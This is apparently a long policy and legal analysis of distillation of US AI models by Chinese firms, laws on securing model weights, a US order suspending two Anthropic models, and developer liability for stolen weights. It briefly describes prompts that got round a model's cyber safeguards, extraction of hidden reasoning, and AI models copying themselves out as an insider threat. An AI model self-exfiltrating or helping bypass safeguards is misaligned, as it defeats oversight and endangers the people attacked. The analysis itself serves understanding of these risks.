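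The advisory carries weight because the agencies can draw on intelligence that no company has. But they published little evidence that outsiders could check, and some details are odd. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was on sale until later in 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away for anyone to download and build on. These slips are a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which models were distilled from which, but they do not undermine the main accusation.

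### What China and the companies reply

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander". After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

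The fullest reply came from Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He told the state-run *Global Times* that distillation is a common technique across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Distillation is common, but that does not explain why anyone would need 25,000 false accounts.

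### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The three agencies call distillation "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic says more cautiously that their progress depends on it "in significant part". Neither has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do that for their own models.

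The quantities are hard to interpret. Developers use distilled answers late in training, when a modest amount of good material can change a model a great deal, so billions of tokens can matter even though a leading model trains on trillions. DeepSeek showed this in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model to make much smaller models good at mathematics and programming. By that measure, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have made a large difference. The 150,000 that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would matter less, although DeepSeek allegedly drew on other American models too.

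Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A company that copies its competitors would lag behind them, but so would one that did its own research with fewer chips, so the gap does not show how much Chinese companies copy. Computing power still matters. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Chinese chips.

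The American companies also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and it argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The agencies say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs is misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data, but they do not say what that cost was. Distillation probably saved several Chinese developers time and money, but nobody outside those companies appears to know how much.

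### Who can prevent it

The developer can do the most to prevent distillation, because it decides who may open an account, how much a subscriber can use, and how much of the model's reasoning customers see. Anthropic has built software to detect coordinated accounts and tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, whose programmes distillers had exploited most. In October 2026 it also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

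The agencies say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The model's developer could charge heavy users for everything they use, but honest heavy users would pay more too. The developer also has mixed incentives, because a distiller who pays is a customer. However, ClawBeat reports that the campaigns also used stolen credit cards and access keys.

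Cloud companies and resellers have information about customers that the developer lacks. Many customers reach a model through a cloud provider or an aggregator, a service that offers many developers' models through one connection. Some aggregators remove the data that identifies the customer. According to the advisory, the distillers spread their requests over several of these routes and switched automatically when a developer blocked one. Chinese companies have also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and account checks cannot help once those conversations have taken place.

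The government can compare what different companies have seen and add its own intelligence. Companies can sometimes identify a distiller themselves, as Anthropic did, but only the government can impose sanctions or bring criminal charges.

In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, described the government's role. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he warned that distillers can release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost but lack their safeguards. The advisory then set out what companies should do.

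| Party | What it controls or sees | What the memo or advisory calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Accounts, prices, visible reasoning | Detect suspicious use, subtly alter answers to suspected distillers, share findings |
| Cloud firms and resellers | Customers who do not buy directly from the developer | Help developers match activity across services |
| Government | Intelligence, diplomacy, sanctions, prosecution | Share information, help companies coordinate, develop best practices, explore penalties |

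All of this is voluntary for the companies. The agencies addressed their three immediate recommendations to AI developers, so none are directed at resellers that hide their customers' identities.

Altering the answers is the most contentious recommendation. A distiller who trains on subtly worse answers gets a worse model and may not find out why. But a developer will sometimes suspect the wrong person, and The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer would then receive worse answers with no way of knowing. That could be dangerous for someone using the model to check a contract or a medical dose. If the developer blocked the account instead, an innocent customer would at least know that something was wrong.

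Uren thought the memo's measures were reasonable but too weak, and noted that Kratsios did not mention tighter chip controls. President Trump was about to visit Beijing at the time. The State Department did send a formal protest to China and told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

### Sanctions and the bills in Congress

Zhou reports that by mid-October 2026 the Commerce Department had not put any company on its Entity List in response to distillation. One of the six accused companies, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), had been on the list since January 2025, yet the agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but does little to stop someone from using Claude under a false name. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation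 at scale.

Congress has considered two main remedies. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, aims to punish foreign entities that extract abilities from American models, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*. Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), dated 15 November, still urged the government to pass it. A milder, bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance on resisting distillation, Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Neither bill is known to have become law.

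On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report that recommends sharing more information about threats and imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

### Is it theft?

American officials and companies often call distillation theft, but existing law does not clearly treat it as such. The clearest legal claim is breach of contract. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and its regional rules exclude China. But the customer who agreed to those terms may be a reseller using a false name, not Alibaba. Even if Anthropic could prove who was behind the account, it would have to collect any damages from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

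Reverse engineering is lawful, which weakens a trade-secret claim. The developer also sends the model's answers to anyone who pays, so it is hard to argue that they are secret. The developer has a stronger claim to the model's reasoning, which it took steps to hide from customers. The false accounts also help its case, because the federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

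*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers developers some encouragement. Compulife provided free life-insurance quotes online, and a hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. A federal appeals court held that copying so much of the underlying database could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that collecting 28.8 million exchanges is similar. But the hacker's program copied part of an existing database, whereas a distiller produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the old one.

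Copyright is less promising. American law protects works by human authors, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in text that its model wrote. Developers' terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. The distiller does not copy the weights, and copyright does not cover an ability such as being good at mathematics.

Artists, authors and news publishers are suing American developers for training on copyrighted work without permission, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. The developers argue that such training is fair use. The more broadly courts accept that argument, the harder it becomes to say that training on Claude's answers is wrong in itself.

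Criminal law applies more easily to parts of these campaigns than to a campaign as a whole. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main computer-crime statute merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Using stolen credit cards or access keys is much easier to prosecute. Lying about one's identity to buy a service the seller would otherwise have refused to provide might also be fraud. A new law could penalise deception to gain access, so that officials would not have to decide how much one model may lawfully learn from another, a question that also affects university researchers and small companies.

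### Has the developer accepted the risk?

A developer that sells a model's answers knows that competitors will study them, just as a chip maker knows that rivals will examine its chips. The developer also earns money from every sale, and it could choose to sell less by limiting its best model to customers whose identity it has checked, or by not releasing it. On this view, taxpayers should not have to protect a business from the predictable results of selling its product.

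That argument is persuasive about lost sales. Some of the developer's loss is a gain for others. The House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, have adopted Chinese models because the models are cheap and work well.

It is weaker when the abilities are dangerous, because the people at risk never agreed to the sale. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, because its weights are public. They also cite reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model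 to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn.

Nobody has shown that distillation supplied the skills used against those banks. Chinese developers might have reached the same level through their own research, and they chose to publish the weights. But if distillation made such a model available even a few months earlier, banks and hospitals had that much less time to repair their systems, a loss that would not appear in the accounts of the firm whose model was copied.

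The developer has therefore accepted the risk of competition, but it cannot accept a risk to hospitals on their behalf. Only the developer can compare all its accounts, so it can probably prevent distillation campaigns that run through them at the lowest cost. It has much less control over a hidden reseller or a market in secondhand conversations, and it cannot punish Alibaba. At present, a developer that checks its customers carefully loses some of them to less careful competitors, and a distiller can move to those competitors too.

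## The security duties that law now places on AI developers

A law that bound every developer could remove the advantage that careless companies have over careful ones. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that touch on the security of model weights, though each lets developers decide much of what counts as good security. The US government has no comparable statute. It has relied on voluntary agreements and export controls, which it used in June 2026 to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

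### Europe: "an adequate level" of protection

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and cover any company that sells such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

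The Act does not define "adequate". The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which was drafted by independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Signing the code is optional, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused.

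Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, who must include outside criminals, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The Code describes the outside criminals as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company at the start. Insiders include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that try to copy themselves out. These are roughly the attackers that RAND assigns to SL3, and the Code mentions RAND's report as relevant guidance.

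The Code does not list foreign states among the attackers that every signatory must plan for. But signatories must consider how capable their models are and will become, and a company that publicly discusses the threat from foreign intelligence services, as Anthropic does, can hardly call them unexpected. The AI Office could ask why a company builds models that it cannot protect from such attackers, but the Code gives it no clear test for judging the answer.

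A signatory must keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt those copies, and decrypt them only in temporary memory for legitimate use. It must check the backgrounds of people who could get access to the weights, and review at least every six months who is authorised. It must also make it harder to copy the weights through its own software, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The most detailed measures cover only weights, so they would have done little to protect the 2,000 pages about supercomputers that Linwei Ding took from Google.

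Under the Code, a model is exempt from the security duty if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from it. Older closed models therefore become exempt as open ones improve. For other models, the duty lasts until the developer publishes or deletes the weights.

The Act is weak on unreleased models because its definition excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Signatories to the Code promise to protect a model throughout its life, including during training, but a developer that has not signed might argue that it has no duty to protect an unreleased model, which could be its most valuable one.

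### How Europe checks, and what a breach costs

The AI Office checks compliance mainly by reading signatories' reports. A signatory must normally submit its report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must state the signatory's Security Goal, list its measures and explain how they meet the goal. Only national security law can justify redactions, so the AI Office can read the kind of caveats that Anthropic removed from its public risk report in August.

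This is better than trusting a public summary, but it has gaps. The report can arrive months after a thief could have copied the weights from the training computers, although the AI Office sees the company's general safety framework somewhat earlier. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews only where a company lacks adequate expertise, and the company makes that judgement first. The AI Office has no duty to test security by attempting a break-in itself, whereas America's nuclear regulator stages mock attacks on reactors.

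Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not publicly known to have fined anyone over the security of model weights.

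For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. A security measure that left the company $220 million a year worse off, as in the earlier example, would still be worth installing if skipping it carried a 15% chance each year of the maximum fine. The Commission can fine a company before any theft occurs, so the fine can influence even a company that never expects one. But a 15% chance is high for a regulator that relies so heavily on what companies tell it.

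The Code is clearest about what a developer must do after a theft. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights by an outsider, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody was hurt. As with the Pentagon's reporting rule, the report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that have not signed the Code have more room to stay silent, because the Act itself defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, and a theft may have no such consequences at first.

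### California: keep the promise you published

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders.

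California's law sets no minimum level of security. A company could publish a plan to stop only amateur hackers and comply by carrying it out. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework, publishes a misleading statement about it or fails to report an incident. A company runs a greater legal risk by promising SL4 and falling short than by promising SL2 and achieving it. Pentagon contractors face a similar incentive to promise less under the False Claims Act.

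Publication still has some value because it lets customers, journalists and competitors compare what different developers promise, which was harder when each company chose whether to publish anything. A company that weakens its framework in an important way must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It may redact details to protect its security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

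The duty to report a theft is much weaker. AGORA's copy of the law defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign state copies a model and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report it to California. The developer may not have to report it even if criminals later use that copy to empty bank accounts. A separate category covers catastrophic harm, but it applies only to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in certain circumstances, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

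When the duty applies, the developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But a theft counts as an incident only after it has hurt someone, so the 24-hour rule does not require a warning before the first injury.

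There is a reasonable case for some reporting threshold. "Unauthorised access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and a state emergency office has little use for hundreds of such reports. Each report would also describe a weakness of interest to spies. But legislators could have solved both problems by requiring reports only when weights leave the company's control. An injury threshold suits accidents but works poorly for theft, because a thief may hide the copy for years and officials most need the warning before anyone has used it.

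Employees may be a better source of warnings. AGORA's text protects staff who handle the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the company has broken the law, which includes breaking its published framework. For this purpose the law defines an incident more broadly, to include thefts that lead to loss of property. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Frits Veerman had no such protection when he warned FDO about Khan. Unlike a whistleblower under the False Claims Act, the employee gets no share of the penalty.

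### New York: the same threshold, a shorter deadline

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of California's, including the computing and revenue thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the final law also counts a theft of weights only if it causes death or injury.

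That condition was a late change. An earlier New York State Senate text counted the theft, accidental release or "escape" of a model's weights as a safety incident if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, a developer would probably have had to report a foreign state's theft of its best model straight away. A federal bill from July 2026, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), would go further by counting any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident.

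New York is stricter than California in other ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe that it occurred, so it cannot delay the report by prolonging its investigation. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Large developers must share the office's costs, much as American reactor owners pay for most of their regulator's budget.

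Large developers must register with the office every two years, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The same threshold applies to foreign owners of cleared defence contractors, but New York's law does not limit an owner's influence.

The New York State Senate's text bars private lawsuits based on the Act. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, most obviously the thief in a case of theft, was responsible for the harm. The new office can consider extra reporting requirements, which might allow it to require reports of thefts that have harmed nobody. A developer could object that the legislature considered that duty and removed it.

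### The federal rule on weights that never took hold

For two decades export controls on computing applied mainly to hardware, and those on AI have mostly covered chips. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to model weights through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless anyone could download their weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send covered weights to many countries and would have had to meet security conditions to store them abroad.

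Weights suit export law well because they are "the actual technology item itself", according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A company can also send, store and count them. But American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A control on weights can therefore stop a developer's foreign engineers from working on its model.

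The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Even in force, the rule would have dealt mainly with where developers chose to send their weights, and it set no general standard for guarding weights stored in the United States. When a foreign spy copies a company's weights, the company has not ordinarily exported anything, so export law gives officials little basis for punishing it.

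### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality on short notice.

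Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

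The two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a working cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for others to test. The government published no evidence of its own, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

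On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's department had weighed the "diversion risks" and that he considered the safeguards appropriate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

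### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets officials require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries.

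The order was lawful only if export law covered the models themselves. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that other item. Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models as a whole.

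Answering a customer's question also had to count as exporting the model, which is harder to defend because the customer receives only the answer, not the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not in itself an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked it.

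The department's best argument may be that selling a model's answers begins to resemble handing over the technology if a rival can use them to rebuild much of the model, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because export rules treat ordinary compiled software in the opposite way. Giving a compiled program to a foreign national in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The comparison is imperfect, since distillers have used models' answers on an industrial scale, but it shows how far the department had moved from its own rules.

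The regulation on military intelligence applies to a list of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. Members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department would hold a public consultation and seek review by other agencies if it applied the control generally (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

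An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The legal questions therefore remain largely open, and the department could try the same approach again.

### What Anthropic had to answer for

The government acted because of what foreign users might do with a model they reached through an ordinary account, although nobody had stolen Anthropic's weights. It did not have to show that anyone had been harmed or that Anthropic had been careless, yet Anthropic lost about 19 days of sales of its newest public model. In effect, the government held the developer responsible for who could use a dangerous ability, even if a user had to defeat the safeguards to get it.

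This went much further than anything the government had asked of developers over theft. If the same legal theory held up in court, a developer that unknowingly served Alibaba through a reseller might have exported a controlled model without a licence. Export law allows civil penalties even when the exporter did not know it was breaking the rules, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Developers would then have a strong reason to identify their customers, which competition currently discourages them from doing. They might also turn away honest foreign customers whose identity is expensive to check.

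The order was a poor way to create such a duty. Anthropic could not have looked up how much resistance to bypasses the government required, because no standard existed. No other developer received the same order. Dawn quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. The company had also been in a public dispute with the Pentagon since refusing to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whatever the motive, a company learns little about what to fix if it can't tell whether officials are punishing it for its security or its politics.

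The order could even have slowed the repair, since some of the people who could have improved the safeguards were foreign nationals. Like the Entity List, which crippled Fujian Jinhua in 2018, it let officials act in an afternoon, long before a court could have heard evidence. That speed would be valuable if a model were helping a foreign military, but it also makes mistakes damaging.

The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models in return for commitments from the company, which Lutnick listed in a letter described by Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. They bind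 only Anthropic, and the government can change what it expects without passing a law.

### Early access and the White House Accord

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a milder executive order. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 model to the government in June and then, at officials' request, released it first to a small group of approved partners.

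Early access helps officials learn what a model can do, but they learn much less from it about how well the developer guards the weights. It also gives spies more accounts to attack. Hackers read Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine documents, for example, by breaking into the regulator that had asked for them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, in that no statute sets a fine for breaking its commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) But after June, a company has reason to think that the government might respond in some other way, and that pressure makes its commitments only partly voluntary.

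### China's draft controls

China has begun to treat AI as technology that its own companies might lose. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI technology. Like South Korea's rules on core technologies, export controls govern what an owner chooses to send abroad, so they do little to prevent theft.

### The day after a theft

Suppose an American developer discovers that a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights of its best model. The theft has not yet hurt anyone. The company sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code.

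| Who must be told | When the duty applies | Deadline | Possible cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | At once | 5 days | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, if the silence breaches the AI Act |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | After a death or injury | 15 days | Up to $1m |
| New York's new office, from January 2027 | After a death or injury | 72 hours | Up to $1m, then $3m |
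| The US government | If the developer is Anthropic, under its June promises | None published | New export controls |
| Investors | If its shares trade in the United States and the theft is material | 4 business days after it decides so | Action by the financial regulator |

Officials in Brussels would therefore be entitled to hear about the theft before officials in Washington, even though the United States might lose the most from it. No federal law written for AI developers requires the company to tell the US government. Most companies would probably call the FBI anyway, because they would need help finding the intruder. OpenAI did not call the FBI after it was hacked in 2023, having decided that the hacker was a private individual.

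The European reporting duty might last a long time, because a developer can fix the flaw in its network but can't get the leaked copy back. A signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the remaining risk.

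Under these laws, a developer whose model was stolen would owe nothing to the model's likely victims. It would not have to tell a hospital or a bank that a foreign state now holds a model able to find flaws in their systems, so they might not know to repair those flaws sooner. Nor would it have to warn a competitor that rents computers in the same data centre, although the same intruder could already be inside the competitor's network.

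## Whether a developer should pay for harm done with stolen weights

Suppose criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital. No AI statute lets the hospital sue the model's developer, so it would have to rely on tort law, the general law of compensation for wrongful harm. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence law already covers a developer that fails to take reasonable care of its weights. In one of his examples, an insider steals a badly protected model and uses it to kill many people. Product liability would not apply, because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but negligence would. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

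### Four reasons to make the developer pay

The argument for liability is that the developer created the hazard, profits from it, and could have foreseen the theft and made it less likely. None of this is true of a hospital harmed by someone using the stolen weights, so the hospital should not have to bear the loss.

The developer is responsible at most for the harm that the stolen weights added. If criminals could have downloaded an equally capable model, the theft added little to what they could do. It adds the most when the stolen model is far more capable than any public one.

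Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, wrote for the Institute for Law & AI that developers and their customers take most of the benefits of AI while third parties bear most of the risk. Ramakrishnan replies that such a general technology also helps many people who never pay for it. Either way, a custodian can owe a duty of care without making a profit. An army laboratory, for example, must secure its anthrax even though it earns nothing from it. Profit matters more in deciding who should bear a loss when nobody was careless.

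Foreseeability is the hardest premise to deny, since developers publish policies that describe the thieves they expect.

A developer's ability to make theft less likely depends on the thief. Access limits and two-person approval make it harder for a criminal gang or a bribed employee to succeed. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The premise that the developer could have reduced the risk therefore supports liability for only some thefts.

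### The thief and the custodian

A careless developer can be partly to blame for harm done with its stolen weights, even though the thief did the harm and deserves most of the blame. If a pharmacist leaves the opioid cabinet open overnight and a burglar sells the contents, the pharmacist has wronged the people who overdose, and the burglar is no less guilty. The pharmacist is also a victim of the burglary, but still had a duty to secure drugs that could kill strangers. Owners are free to be careless with their property only when the loss would be theirs alone.

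Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided, and the thief will rarely pay any of it. American courts have dismissed lawsuits against foreign governments over hacking from abroad, including one against Ethiopia in 2017.

No company can stop a determined state every time, which is a good reason not to make developers pay for every theft. But it hardly excuses a developer that left a known flaw open for months. One could also reply that a company that cannot protect a model could wait before building it. Ramakrishnan cites a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Few judges would want to apply this reasoning to AI and decide whether a company should have trained its model.

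The most serious objection is that defending against foreign states is the government's job. American law accepts this for enemy attacks on nuclear reactors. But the hospital would struggle to recover anything from the government, because federal law bars most claims over officials' policy judgements, such as how much help to give a private company. If the government's duty excuses the developer and nobody can enforce that duty, the hospital bears the loss. The objection would be stronger if the government had promised specific protection and compensated victims when it failed.

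### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, the owner must take it if *B* is less than the reduction in *P* × *L*.

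The security measure in the opening example cost $300 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%.

| Losses counted | *L* | Expected loss avoided each year | Must the firm install the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own | $2bn | $80m | No |
| Everyone's | $52bn | $2.08bn | Yes |
| The firm's, plus a tenth of other people's | $7bn | $280m | No |

The result depends on whose losses count. A manager may consider only the first row, but a court would go further because negligence law exists to protect other people. The third row is a real possibility because courts seldom compensate purely financial losses. After a building collapse and a construction accident closed busy parts of Manhattan, New York's highest court allowed claims only from those who had suffered personal injury or property damage, and a country's lost military lead is neither. If only $5 billion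 of other people's $50 billion loss is injury or property damage, and a court ignores the rest, the firm can lawfully decline a measure whose value to society is almost seven times its price.

In practice nobody knows *P*, and jurors do not do this calculation. Under California's standard instructions, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and evidence about other companies helps them. According to an article in Lawfare, courts generally treat failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and breaking a law meant to prevent the harm as even stronger evidence. But matching competitors is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although few tugs had them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Even if every AI developer stops at SL3, a court could find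 that SL3 was too little.

### When someone else's crime breaks the chain

The *Restatement of Torts* is an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. Under its general rule, someone who merely gave a criminal the opportunity to commit a deliberate crime is usually not responsible for it, unless they should have realised the crime was likely. Section 449 of the second edition adds that when conduct is negligent because a crime was likely, the crime does not excuse it. For example, a night watchman who fell asleep cannot use the burglary as his defence. The section fits model weights well because theft is the main reason for guarding them.

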